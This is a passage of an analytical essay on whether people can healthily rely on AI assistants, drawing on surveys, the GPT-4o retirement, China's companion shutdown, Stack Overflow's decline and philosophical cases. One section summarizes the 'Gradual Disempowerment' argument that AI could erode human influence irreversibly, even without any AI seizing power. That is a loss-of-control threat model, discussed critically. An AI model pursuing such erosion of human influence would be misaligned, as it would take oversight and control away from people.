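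These amounts measure what people think they would lose, not whether they could manage without the assistant. In the invented example, the bookkeeper loses $1,000 of income in her first four weeks without it. She would be right to refuse $500 to give it up, even though she passed the exit test with the 80% floor. A student might accept $10 and then find that he can't write his essay. The Korean participants often underestimated how long their work would take unaided, and people answering a survey can make the same mistake.

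Nobody in the survey had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers may be biased, and that people might want more than twelve times the monthly amount to go without for a year. The amount people would accept also depends on how much they need the money, so a person short of rent might accept $200 for a month that would leave her desperately lonely.

### Losing a companion

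Some of the strongest reactions have come from people who lost one model but still had others. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5, then restored it within days after protests. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

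In *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, Small (2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. Others mainly missed the model as a tool. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as treating it as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and about 6% did both. One creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had made the choice for them.

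The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a campaign's hashtag, so the percentages describe campaigners, not users in general. The same limit applies to the much larger collection in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, for which Wu (2026) gathered 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu concluded that users do not necessarily see a technically newer model as a replacement. For some users, the loss began before the model was gone, because from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

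A comparison over time better shows how the mood changed. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: the arrival of GPT-5 and the 2023 removal of erotic role-play from Replika, an AI companion app.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
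| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. The mentions of mental health included words such as "depressed" and "suicide", which are worrying but are not diagnoses. Reddit users tend to be unusually enthusiastic, and De Freitas points out that some of them may already have had fewer friends. Thirty days is also too short to show who recovered.

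In China, a rule that took effect on July 15, 2026 restricted AI services that encourage emotional dependence. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their AI companions. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that one woman cried for days.

*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) followed several users into the month after the deletion. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant and works until nearly one in the morning, used to end each day by telling her companion that she was finally done. She had never told anyone about him. Outwardly, her life went on as before, but a month after the deletion she was still so distracted that she cut her hand in the kitchen without noticing, and she fell asleep rereading old messages.

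She had decided not to move her companion elsewhere. Others tried to move theirs by exporting years of conversation into programs on their own computers. A graduate student couldn't transfer hers because another user had created the character and the platform's transfer option didn't cover her chats. Being able to transfer it would have helped her, but some users believed that a companion rebuilt from the same records would not be the same one.

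### What grief can and cannot show

Such grief does not prove that the reliance was unhealthy. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that are easy to confuse. The paper proposes definitions for AI used in mental health care and contains no new data. The last column of the table applies its distinctions to the exit test.

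| Pattern | What Kelly and colleagues mean by it | What it suggests about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | Emotional pain at losing an AI agent after becoming attached to it | Stopping has a cost, but the person may still manage |
| Dependency | Psychological reliance on the agent for support or daily coping | The person may fall below the floor until something else provides that support |
| Addiction-like use | Preoccupation, loss of control and distress when cutting down | The person may decide to stop and fail to do so |

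One person can show all three patterns or only one. Cheng Yu grieved but kept working. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion and is working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Unlike crying over a deleted companion, needing help to cut down is a warning sign. But "generative AI addiction" is not a formal diagnosis, and Kelly and colleagues treat it as a hypothesized risk.

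Grief at losing an assistant isn't enough to show that relying on it was unhealthy. People grieve when they lose things they care about, and a widow's heartbreak doesn't count against her marriage. De Freitas likewise told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can bring a sense of security and support. Kelly and colleagues add that distress after a sudden withdrawal may be an expected response and may also raise a consumer protection question.

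An earlier study of Replika, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. A human friend can also leave, but a company can remove an AI companion's personality for thousands of users at once, for commercial or legal reasons. This is a good argument about the company's power over users, but it doesn't show that their grief is itself a disorder.

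Grief therefore counts as an exit cost, and it can be large enough to push someone over the ceiling. To learn whether the person can manage, one also has to look at whether she eats, works and sees anyone, and whether the pain eases after some months. The posts collected after the updates contain hardly any of this information.

How a relationship with an AI ends also affects how much it hurts. Kelly and colleagues cite psychotherapy research in which clients who agreed with their therapist to end therapy felt prepared, while those whose therapist ended it were disappointed and worried. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found a similar pattern in online communities of companion users. People who chose the ending themselves and saw it as final found closure more easily, while those who blamed the platform and thought the change could be undone got stuck in long cycles of trying to fix it.

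Losing GPT-4o because OpenAI retired it is harsher than deciding to give it up, and the distress people feel after a forced loss is probably greater than what they would feel if they chose to leave. But someone who never wants to leave may find out how hard it is to go without the assistant only if they lose it involuntarily.

### Absences that people expect to end

When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, some users tried to build their own version through OpenAI's service for software developers (Fortune, 2026). Eight months later, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) found that the campaign to save the model was still going. Some supporters hoped it would return, and one had proposed that OpenAI publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. OpenAI had already restored the model once, so the hope of a return had some basis, but that hope also gave supporters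 a reason to wait instead of adjusting.

People who lose a working tool have a similar reason to wait. Suppose the bookkeeper could relearn the tax rules on vehicles in 20 hours, and that knowing them would save her four hours a week whenever she has no assistant. She would make up the time after five weeks. If she expects the assistant back on Monday, or even in a month, it makes sense to get by and leave the difficult questions for later. An observer who saw her struggle might conclude that she couldn't manage, when she had only decided that relearning the rules wasn't worth the time.

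A short absence can also make losing an assistant look easier than it is. For a few days, someone with clients can live on savings, work late and ask the clients to be patient, but she couldn't keep any of that up for a year. The first four days of the Italian ban looked much better than the whole month.

| Absence | How long it lasted | Did people expect the assistant back? | Could they use other AI tools? |
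|---|---|---|---|
| Korean diary study | Four working days | Yes | No, by agreement |
| METR's tasks without AI | One task at a time | Yes | No, by agreement |
| Italy's ban | About four weeks | Uncertain | Yes |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Permanent so far | Some did | Yes |
| Chinese companions | Permanent so far | Some did | Yes |

None of these groups went without every AI tool for a long time while believing the change was permanent. People in that situation would have the most reason to relearn old skills, find a colleague to ask or build a different routine. The strict version of the exit test is about that situation, and the closest evidence comes from ten people who knew they could have their assistants back after four days.

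## When the human alternatives disappear

Someone who gives up an assistant needs an alternative. The bookkeeper could phone a retired colleague, post a question on a forum, or ask her clients for more time. But the colleague may no longer take calls, people on the forum may no longer answer, and clients may no longer be willing to wait a week. She can therefore lose the ability to stop using the assistant even if her own skills haven't changed.

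### An advice service that loses its clients

Suppose a tax advice service spends $500,000 a year on fixed costs such as rent and salaries. It earns $100 a year from each client after other expenses, so it needs 5,000 clients to break even. It starts with 8,000. Clients then leave for AI assistants one at a time, and no new ones arrive.

| Clients who have left | Clients remaining | Yearly result | Can a former client return? |
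|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,000 | $200,000 surplus | Yes |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | $100,000 surplus | Yes |
| 3,000 | 5,000 | Breaks even | Yes |
| 3,001 | 4,999 | $100 loss | No, because the service closes |

Each of the first 3,000 people to leave could have come back the next morning by making a phone call. Although every departure was reversible when the client made it, the combined effect of all 3,001 is not. The closure also affects the 4,999 clients who never left. A woman who used an assistant but counted on the service as her fallback could pass the exit test the day before the closure and fail it the day after, even though she had changed nothing herself.

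Reopening a service takes more clients than keeping it open. If hiring and training new advisers cost $250,000, and the owners wanted to recover that over five years, a new service would have to earn another $50,000 a year and would need 5,500 clients. With 5,200 willing clients, the old service would have survived, but nobody would start a new one.

A real service facing a $100 loss would raise its fees or shorten its hours before closing. With 4,000 clients, it would have to earn $125 from each, and the higher fee might drive more of them away. An adviser who works alone from home has few fixed costs and could stay open with a handful of clients, so the model fits call centers and clinics better than sole traders.

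The economist Burton Weisbrod described this problem in 1964, using parks and hospitals as examples. People may value being able to use a service they seldom or never use, but a service that charges only its users collects nothing for being available. In the example, once 4,000 clients have left, the yearly shortfall is $100,000. Those former clients could cover it by paying $25 a year each. But nobody is collecting the money, and each of them would be better off if the others paid instead.

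### Leaving alone and leaving together

People may be able to stop relying on AI assistants one at a time but not all at once. Suppose twenty bookkeepers in a town all plan to fall back on the same retired colleague, who has time to help only one of them. Each would pass the exit test if assessed individually. But if their professional body banned assistants, all twenty would call the colleague in the same week, and nineteen would get no help.

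The opposite can also happen, when employees could all stop using an assistant together but each would risk her job by stopping alone. An accounting firm might expect ten tax returns a week from each employee because a return takes four hours with an assistant. If a return takes eight hours without one, an employee who stops alone finishes five and may lose her job. If every firm stopped, five would become the normal target and nobody would seem slow.

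### Human customer service

Companies have cut human customer service and, in some cases, brought part of it back. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so customers could always reach a human. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them that August and admitted it had been wrong to consider the roles unnecessary. But the software company Salesforce said in September 2025 that it had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000.

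These are the companies' own accounts, and a few well-known cases can't show how common such reversals are, but they do show that closure isn't always final. Klarna still had money and customers, and there were many experienced agents it could hire. It could also decide by itself to restore the service, whereas the advice service would need thousands of former clients to return.

### A forum without questions

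Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, now gets only a tiny fraction of the new questions it once did. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) ("Stack Overflow below 1,000 questions a month") uses monthly counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
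| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts vary somewhat with the date of the query and exclude deleted questions. PPC Land (2026) points out that older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

AI did not cause all of the decline. The monthly number of questions had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT appeared, and Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. The site also had a reputation for treating beginners harshly. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, cited by PPC Land, 49% met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. But this unfriendliness had existed for years, so it can't easily explain why questions fell so suddenly, from more than 1.3 million in 2022 to about 109,000 in 2025.

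At first, the loss seemed fairly harmless. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, which found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or roughly 1,672 a month. People seemed to be taking routine questions to a chatbot and saving the unusual ones for other people. That pattern can't have lasted on the same scale, because the site received fewer questions in all of September 2026 than that monthly increase.

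A programmer who gives up AI can still look up an old error message on Stack Overflow, where roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers remain. The company is therefore partly right when it argues, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that predictions of its demise confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. But the archive is much less useful for software released last month, and it can't answer a follow-up question.

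Seven smaller sites on the same network show how a community may empty. Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed them from 2016 to 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). On the two sites with the most code, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell from 11.5% to 6.0% after generative AI arrived. It fell less on the statistics, physics and chemistry sites, from 12.7% to 9.7%, and on the cooking and travel sites, from 6.9% to 5.1%. The most active users of the code-heavy sites stayed at about the same rate as before, but too few newcomers arrived to replace those who left. On the data science site, the connected core of users who answered one another shrank from 70 in 2019 to four in 2024. The typical wait for a first answer grew by two to five hours in all three groups of sites.

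Regulars may be less loyal elsewhere. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors, which found that those with the highest reputations were leaving disproportionately. Both patterns create the same difficulty for someone who wants to return. A forum has no $500,000 rent to pay, but it needs experts to answer newcomers and questions that experts find worth answering.

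Many people still want human answers. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 users and interviewed 11, and found that they still turned to online communities for complex questions and for those where trust mattered. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents looked for answers by asking an AI, but 72% said they turned to the people they work with for specific answers. Perhaps programmers are quicker to give up asking strangers than colleagues.

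### Colleagues who are no longer asked

Asking a colleague for help, unlike asking an assistant, takes up the colleague's time, reveals that the asker doesn't know something, and creates a favor to return. But small requests are also how people learn who can help with what. If the bookkeeper hasn't called her former colleague in two years, asking for a week of emergency help will be awkward, even if the colleague is free.

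Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, had 248 knowledge workers judge short descriptions of work situations that varied in whether and how the worker used AI. Participants were less inclined to ask colleagues for help after imagining a task done with AI than after imagining the same kind of task done without it. The difference was largest for brainstorming. Managers' relationships with colleagues were less vulnerable than those of non-managers. Participants were more willing to ask for help when the AI was used in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it.

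Because the researchers varied the situations, the drop can't be explained by unsociable people choosing to use AI. But the study measured what people expected to do in imagined situations, and they may act differently in actual offices. SmarterArticles mentions a study of about 12,000 office workers in which generative AI widened people's networks but also steered them toward colleagues they already relied on. Some AI users may therefore know more people but have fewer new people to turn to for help.

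Evidence about friends is weaker. Chow and colleagues cite research that links companion chatbots to less contact with other people, especially among users with social anxiety or few friends, but such users may have been withdrawing already. More people also have no colleagues to ask. In Stack Overflow's survey, the share of developers who said they worked in an organization of one rose from 4% to 10%, and Stack Overflow has heard of people using AI agents to start businesses alone.

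Employers can remove the option of working without AI by setting deadlines that only people who use it can meet. There are few good measurements of this. The Korean workers who gave up assistants for four days told Oh and colleagues that AI use had become a norm at work, but they were describing how the pressure felt, which doesn't establish whether deadlines had changed. A useful study would compare the time employers allowed for the same task before and after their staff began using AI.

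### Products that users wish nobody had

If someone would be worse off quitting a product because other people use it, her continued use doesn't show that she is glad it exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 US college students.

The experiment on each app had three steps, which the 2023 version of the paper sets out:

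1. Students stated how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs.
2. They stated how much they would need if the other participating students at their college were also being paid to deactivate.
3. They chose between keeping the app and having everyone in the study at their college deactivate it, themselves included, and stated what they would need or would pay for that.

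The students' answers could have real consequences. The researchers told them they would carry out the large deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the college's students.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary, estimates that four weeks of TikTok was worth an average of $55 to its users while others kept using it, and $39 when fewer did. The same users would have paid an average of $24 for everyone on campus, including themselves, to lose it. Their most common reason for using an app they wanted gone was fear of missing out.

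The two amounts can be combined. Let *u* be what using the product is worth to someone when most others use it, and *v* what going without is worth when most others use it. Both are measured against a world where nobody has the product, which counts as zero. The person keeps using the product if *u* > *v*. She is in what Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap if, in addition,

*u* < 0.

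For the average TikTok user in the study, *u* is −$24. Since *u* − *v* is $55, *v* is −$79. TikTok looked valuable because being the only one without it was even worse than having it. This calculation treats the campus-wide shutdown as a world without TikTok, which is only roughly true because friends at other colleges would still have it.

To check whether students just disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of everyone putting down their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment on map and navigation apps, which do little harm to people who don't use them. Users wanted to keep those apps even when asked about everyone giving them up.

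Assistants could resemble either product, depending on the job. If someone privately asks an assistant how long to boil an egg, nobody else is worse off. The bookkeeper's work is closer to the TikTok case because she competes with other bookkeepers. For her to be in a trap, three things would have to be true:

- other bookkeepers' use of assistants makes it more costly for her to go without, for instance because clients expect lower fees and faster replies;
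- she is still better off using an assistant than being the only one without;
- she is worse off than she would be if no bookkeeper had one.

In the earlier invented figures, the bookkeeper earned $800 a week before she had an assistant and earns $1,000 now. If that gain is due to assistants, she is not in a trap, even though stopping would hurt her. She would be in a trap if competition pushed her income down to $750 while a bookkeeper without an assistant could earn only $500. Her clients might still benefit from lower bills, so a trap for people who use a product at work is not necessarily a loss for society.

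The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't show how common such traps are, because its question about giving up AI for a month corresponds only to the first step of the TikTok experiment. The typical user's price for giving up AI rose between 2025 and 2026, but that could be either because AI had become more useful or because going without it had become more of a handicap. Asking bookkeepers, students and programmers the third question would help separate the two explanations. Companies also have a reason to make going without AI unpleasant, since that raises demand just as a better product does.

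Sensible individual choices could also leave everyone worse off in another way. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models pairs of people who share the benefit of joint work. Each person can do their part, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because later AI models train on that output. With one set of values from the paper, half the population ends up using AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The model also allows for habit, so people who use AI for tedious tasks keep using it for work where it does harm.

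The result depends on the assumption that widespread use degrades AI. Without that assumption, introducing AI never lowers average welfare in the model. So far, assistants have improved rapidly while the amount of AI-written text has grown, which suggests that developers have avoided or outweighed the damage. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe doesn't depend on AI getting worse, and could arise just as easily with an excellent assistant as with a poor one.

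### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry about lost alternatives to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does most of the work and thinking, that need weakens, and so does people's influence through strikes, purchases and votes, even if no AI system seizes power.

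Two steps in the argument explain how people could lose the ability to stop relying on AI. The first is competitive pressure. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so the firms that would have preserved a human alternative are the ones that go out of business. The second is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it and employers stop funding the training, which creates a shortage of skilled people that makes AI necessary.

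Anticipatory disinvestment would make the advice service more fragile than it appears in the table. The service might close while it still had 7,000 clients and a healthy surplus, because its advisers were retiring and no young person wanted to learn a trade that seemed to have no future. Even a false forecast could have this effect if enough people believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. A government could try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people would have money to influence the government and public opinion. They conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible and might even end in extinction. At that point, one person cancelling a subscription would make no difference.

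This argument is about where incentives lead, and most of what it predicts has not happened. The paper itself notes that labor's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. In an opinion essay, *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) makes the related claim that building AI into everyday systems makes it increasingly impractical to disengage, but he offers no measurements. Human services and training could still be vulnerable to falling demand even if humanity is not on course to lose control, and that vulnerability alone would make one person's exit depend on what everyone else does.

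### Legal rights to a human

Some laws try to keep a person available regardless of demand. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. European data protection authorities say the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

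Customer-service rules cover more ordinary conversations. An EU directive whose rules have applied since June 2026 covers companies that sell financial services at a distance. If they use online tools such as chatbots, they must let consumers reach a human before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain passed a broader law in December 2025. It requires large companies and suppliers of basic services, such as energy and telecommunications, to connect callers to a person on request, and sets a three-minute target for answering most calls. It gave companies a year to adapt.

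These duties change the outcome of the threshold model, because a company can't close its human service when too few customers use it. All customers pay for the service through their bills, which is a rough solution to Weisbrod's problem, since people who never phone also benefit from having the option.

The laws leave large gaps, however. The bookkeeper can ask for a person to review her loan application if a bank's software rejects it. But the laws don't help her find a person to explain how to account for a van bought on credit, because her assistant is giving her advice rather than making a decision about her. A right to speak to a bank's employee doesn't keep an independent adviser in business either, and the employee may just read out what an assistant suggests. Governments can't order programmers to answer strangers' questions, or the bookkeeper's friends to stay in the habit of helping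 her, but they could pay to keep some services and training places open when demand is low, as they do with rural bus routes.

### People who never had an adviser

All of this assumes that people had a human alternative to lose, but many never had one they could afford. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant who asks an assistant what her eviction notice means has usually not given up a lawyer to do so. The assistant adds to her options, and if she stopped using it, she would have the same ones as before.

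Human help could also be unpleasant, even for people who had it. An assistant doesn't close a beginner's question as a duplicate, and it is available at two in the morning. Someone too embarrassed to ask a colleague may ask an assistant instead and learn something they otherwise wouldn't have.

Access to an assistant can be a net benefit even if the advice service closes. Suppose 40,000 people in the region could never pay the service's fees, and an assistant is worth $50 a year to each of them. Together they gain $2 million a year. The 4,999 clients who stayed to the end would have to lose about $400 a year each to cancel that out. Anyone who wanted to restrict assistants to protect the service would have to justify leaving the 40,000 with nothing again.

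But the gains and losses fall on different people, so an overall gain doesn't compensate those who lose. The losers may include some of the poorest people, who relied on free clinics and volunteers that a funder might now consider unnecessary. Access through an assistant also depends on its price and quality. If the provider started charging $100 a year, the 40,000 would be no worse off than before assistants existed, as long as any free help they once had was still available. The 4,999 former clients would have to pay the new price or manage without advice, because the service they used to pay for would be gone.

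## Is the ability to stop necessary?

A woman whose tax advice service has closed may be unable to give up her assistant, however sensibly she uses it. Under the exit test, that makes her reliance unhealthy. The reasoning has two premises:

1. Reliance is healthy only if the person keeps control over her life.
2. She keeps control over her life only if she could stop relying.

If healthy reliance requires control, and control requires being able to stop, then any reliance that a person can't stop is unhealthy. The arguments about domination and consent give some support to the second premise, but both premises have exceptions.

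A patient under anesthesia controls nothing for several hours, yet her reliance on the surgeon is healthy. Sharma and colleagues point out that children appropriately defer to their parents, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay adds in *Dependency* that some impairments limit the capacity for self-determination. A man with advanced dementia doesn't direct his own care, but the care may still be excellent. The premise about health therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that healthy reliance leaves people as much control as they want and can exercise. For a working bookkeeper, the weaker premise is close to the original one, so the argument depends mainly on whether control requires being able to stop.

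The philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes two kinds of control, using the example of a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. The learner turns right because she wants to. Unknown to her, the instructor would have steered right if she had tried to go left. She has what Fischer calls guidance control, because she steers the car, but not regulative control, because she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. Locke made a similar distinction in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), where he wrote that a paralyzed man sits still voluntarily as long as he prefers to, although he isn't free to move.

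The exit test requires regulative control, which is the ability to do otherwise. But people who say they want to run their own lives may mostly want guidance control, which means making their own decisions, for their own reasons, and seeing them take effect. A learner driver can have guidance control even if the instructor has a second steering wheel and could take over. A republican theorist of freedom would object that the learner is still at the instructor's mercy. That objection is fair when someone has the power to take over, but sometimes nobody does.

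### Insulin, writing and sight

A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, and without injections she dies, often within days or weeks. Before doctors in Toronto first treated a patient successfully in 1922, a child with the disease seldom lived more than a year or two. With insulin, the same child can grow up, hold a job and travel. This reliance fails the exit test completely, because if she stops, her functioning falls to zero and never recovers. But the injections give her control over nearly everything else, so she can control her life as a whole even though she can't stop taking insulin.

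People with diabetes have reason to worry about their insulin supply. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, note that illnesses like diabetes create dependence on medication and increase the risk of further ill health. In the United States, list prices for insulin rose steeply in the 2000s and 2010s, and some people cut or skipped doses because they couldn't pay. Patients needed insulin just as much in countries where it cost them little, so need alone didn't make reliance dangerous.

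A defender of the exit test could answer that the disease caused this inability, not the insulin, whereas an assistant may itself weaken the skills a person would need to stop using it. How a dependence arose does seem to matter, although the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that our responsibilities to vulnerable people don't depend on how they became vulnerable. Kittay objected that this history often determines who should bear the responsibility and what response is appropriate, and Rogers and colleagues agree. The defender might therefore apply the test only where relying on something has destroyed the ability to do without it.

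Literacy is a counterexample to this narrower test. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories. He was partly right. In the 1930s, the scholar Milman Parry worked with a Yugoslav singer, Avdo Međedović, who couldn't read or write and produced an epic of more than 12,000 lines. Few literate people could do anything similar, and no modern country could keep its land titles, drug doses and tax records in people's heads. Writing helped cause that inability, but hardly anyone thinks literate societies are unhealthy because of it.

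The bookkeeper's AI assistant has an owner who could withdraw it, raise its price or change how it handles her records. Reliance on writing is more secure because no company has that control over it. This difference may matter more than the skill she has lost.

The case closest to ordinary AI use is a blind man whose assistant describes images from his phone's camera. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added AI descriptions in 2023. Suppose the man uses such a service to read his mail, find the right bus and check the date on the milk. His sister used to read him his letters, but she has moved abroad. Without the assistant he could still get around with his cane, but a letter from the bank would have to wait until somebody visited. He therefore fails the exit test for reading mail, and that result seems wrong. Practicing without the assistant would not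 teach him to see, and before he had it he depended on his sister having a free evening.

Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analyzed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives. They found that researchers often treated autonomy, meaning acting on one's own values, as doing things without help. In one study they discuss, a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work with a parent. They also point out that a wheelchair user's "independent" travel relies on paved roads, electricity and maintenance. In their view, dependence means living on terms that others impose, which can happen as easily to someone alone with a machine as to someone with human helpers. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers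 creating access together by combining screen readers, help from sighted allies and tips from other disabled people.

The blind man is in danger when a description is wrong, because he can't see the mistake. If the assistant misreads the dose on a medicine bottle, he may never find out. But this is a problem of accuracy, and being able to give up the assistant would not make him any safer while he kept using it.

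### Which lost skills matter

Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers a person only if the skill is "integral to accurate perception, authentic valueception, or value-aligned action". By valueception they mean the capacity to sense directly what matters to oneself. In their view, someone with GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars without being disempowered.

This condition separates jobs that the exit test treats alike. The bookkeeper can see the world accurately and act on her values without being good at laying out a letter. But if she could no longer tell what she thought about forgiving her sister's debt without asking the AI, even a wise answer would replace a judgment that ought to be hers. Tax law falls in between. She can have accurate beliefs about deductions by consulting a reliable source, as bookkeepers always have, but she needs to know enough to notice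 when an answer doesn't fit the client's facts.

*AI as IA* (2025) discusses the fear that people who regularly hand moral and practical reasoning to AI advisers will lose the capacity for it. It describes an imaginary man, Theodore, who carries a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. One defense of Theodore relies on the extended mind thesis, which holds that a tool someone constantly uses and trusts can become part of their mind. If so, Theodore is reasoning whenever the adviser is. The paper suggests that a stronger reply may be that many uses of AI advice need not replace a person's own ethical reasoning, even if some do. The extended-mind defense also has the awkward consequence that a company can rewrite part of Theodore's mind overnight by changing the adviser.

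Whether a skill is integral also depends on circumstances. If an enemy jams a ship's GPS, the stars may be the crew's only way to find their position. The US Naval Academy brought celestial navigation back into its training in 2015, partly over concern about attacks on GPS. A navy can meet this need by training some of its officers, and drivers with phones don't have to learn the skill at all. But nobody else can maintain a person's sense of her own values for her. For the few abilities like this, being able to go without an assistant does seem necessary, at least for people who are capable of it.

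### Three ways to weaken the requirement

Someone who finds the counterexamples convincing can still keep part of the exit test. One revision requires only that a person be able to switch providers. Another requires only that stopping leave her no worse off than before she began. A third accepts other protections in place of exit. The table shows the result of applying each revision to the counterexamples and to a bookkeeper who has forgotten how to judge a deduction.

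| Case | Original test, if it requires going without | Able to change provider | No worse off than before | Other protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with diabetes | Fails | Passes if several companies could supply her | Passes | Passes if her supply and its price are secure |
| Literate society | Fails | Passes, since nobody owns writing | Fails | Passes, since nobody can withdraw writing |
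| Blind man | Fails | Passes if another app works as well | Depends on what "before" means | Passes if he can count on the service and its terms |
| Forgetful bookkeeper | Fails | Passes if a competitor is as good | Fails | Passes if she can count on the service and its terms |

#### Changing provider

Goodin's account of exploitable dependence helps explain why it might be enough to be able to change provider. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* reports, he thought a dependence is open to exploitation only if all of these are true:

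- the relationship is unequal;
- the weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies;
- she depends on that particular supplier for it;
- the supplier has discretion over whether and how to provide it.

If she can switch to a competing supplier, she no longer depends on any particular one, even though she needs the product as much as ever. This revision therefore keeps most of the exit test's protection against a provider's power. It also gives acceptable results for insulin, writing and the blind man, as long as good alternatives exist.

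It no longer tests for skill, so the bookkeeper passes even though she can't judge a deduction. Having several suppliers doesn't always restrain them, either. Three companies sold nearly all the insulin in the United States, and the list prices of competing brands rose together for years.

The revision also makes little sense for companionship. A patient can usually switch brands of insulin with a doctor's guidance, but someone attached to a particular companion, like someone attached to a spouse, doesn't want a substitute.

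#### No worse off than before

If the exit test requires that stopping leave a person no worse off than if she had never started, it becomes a test of whether the reliance has harmed her. Insulin passes this test because a person who would die if she stopped taking it would also have died if she had never taken it.

The word "before" can refer to how someone was when he began using an assistant or to how he would be today if he had never begun. The second comparison seems fairer to the blind man. His sister was still reading him his letters when he got his assistant, so without it he would be worse off now than he was then. But she would have moved abroad anyway, and the assistant didn't cause that loss. A literate society fails on either comparison, because if it gave up writing it would have neither books nor the trained memories that people had without them. Anyone who adopts this revision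 has to call literacy unhealthy or make an exception for it.

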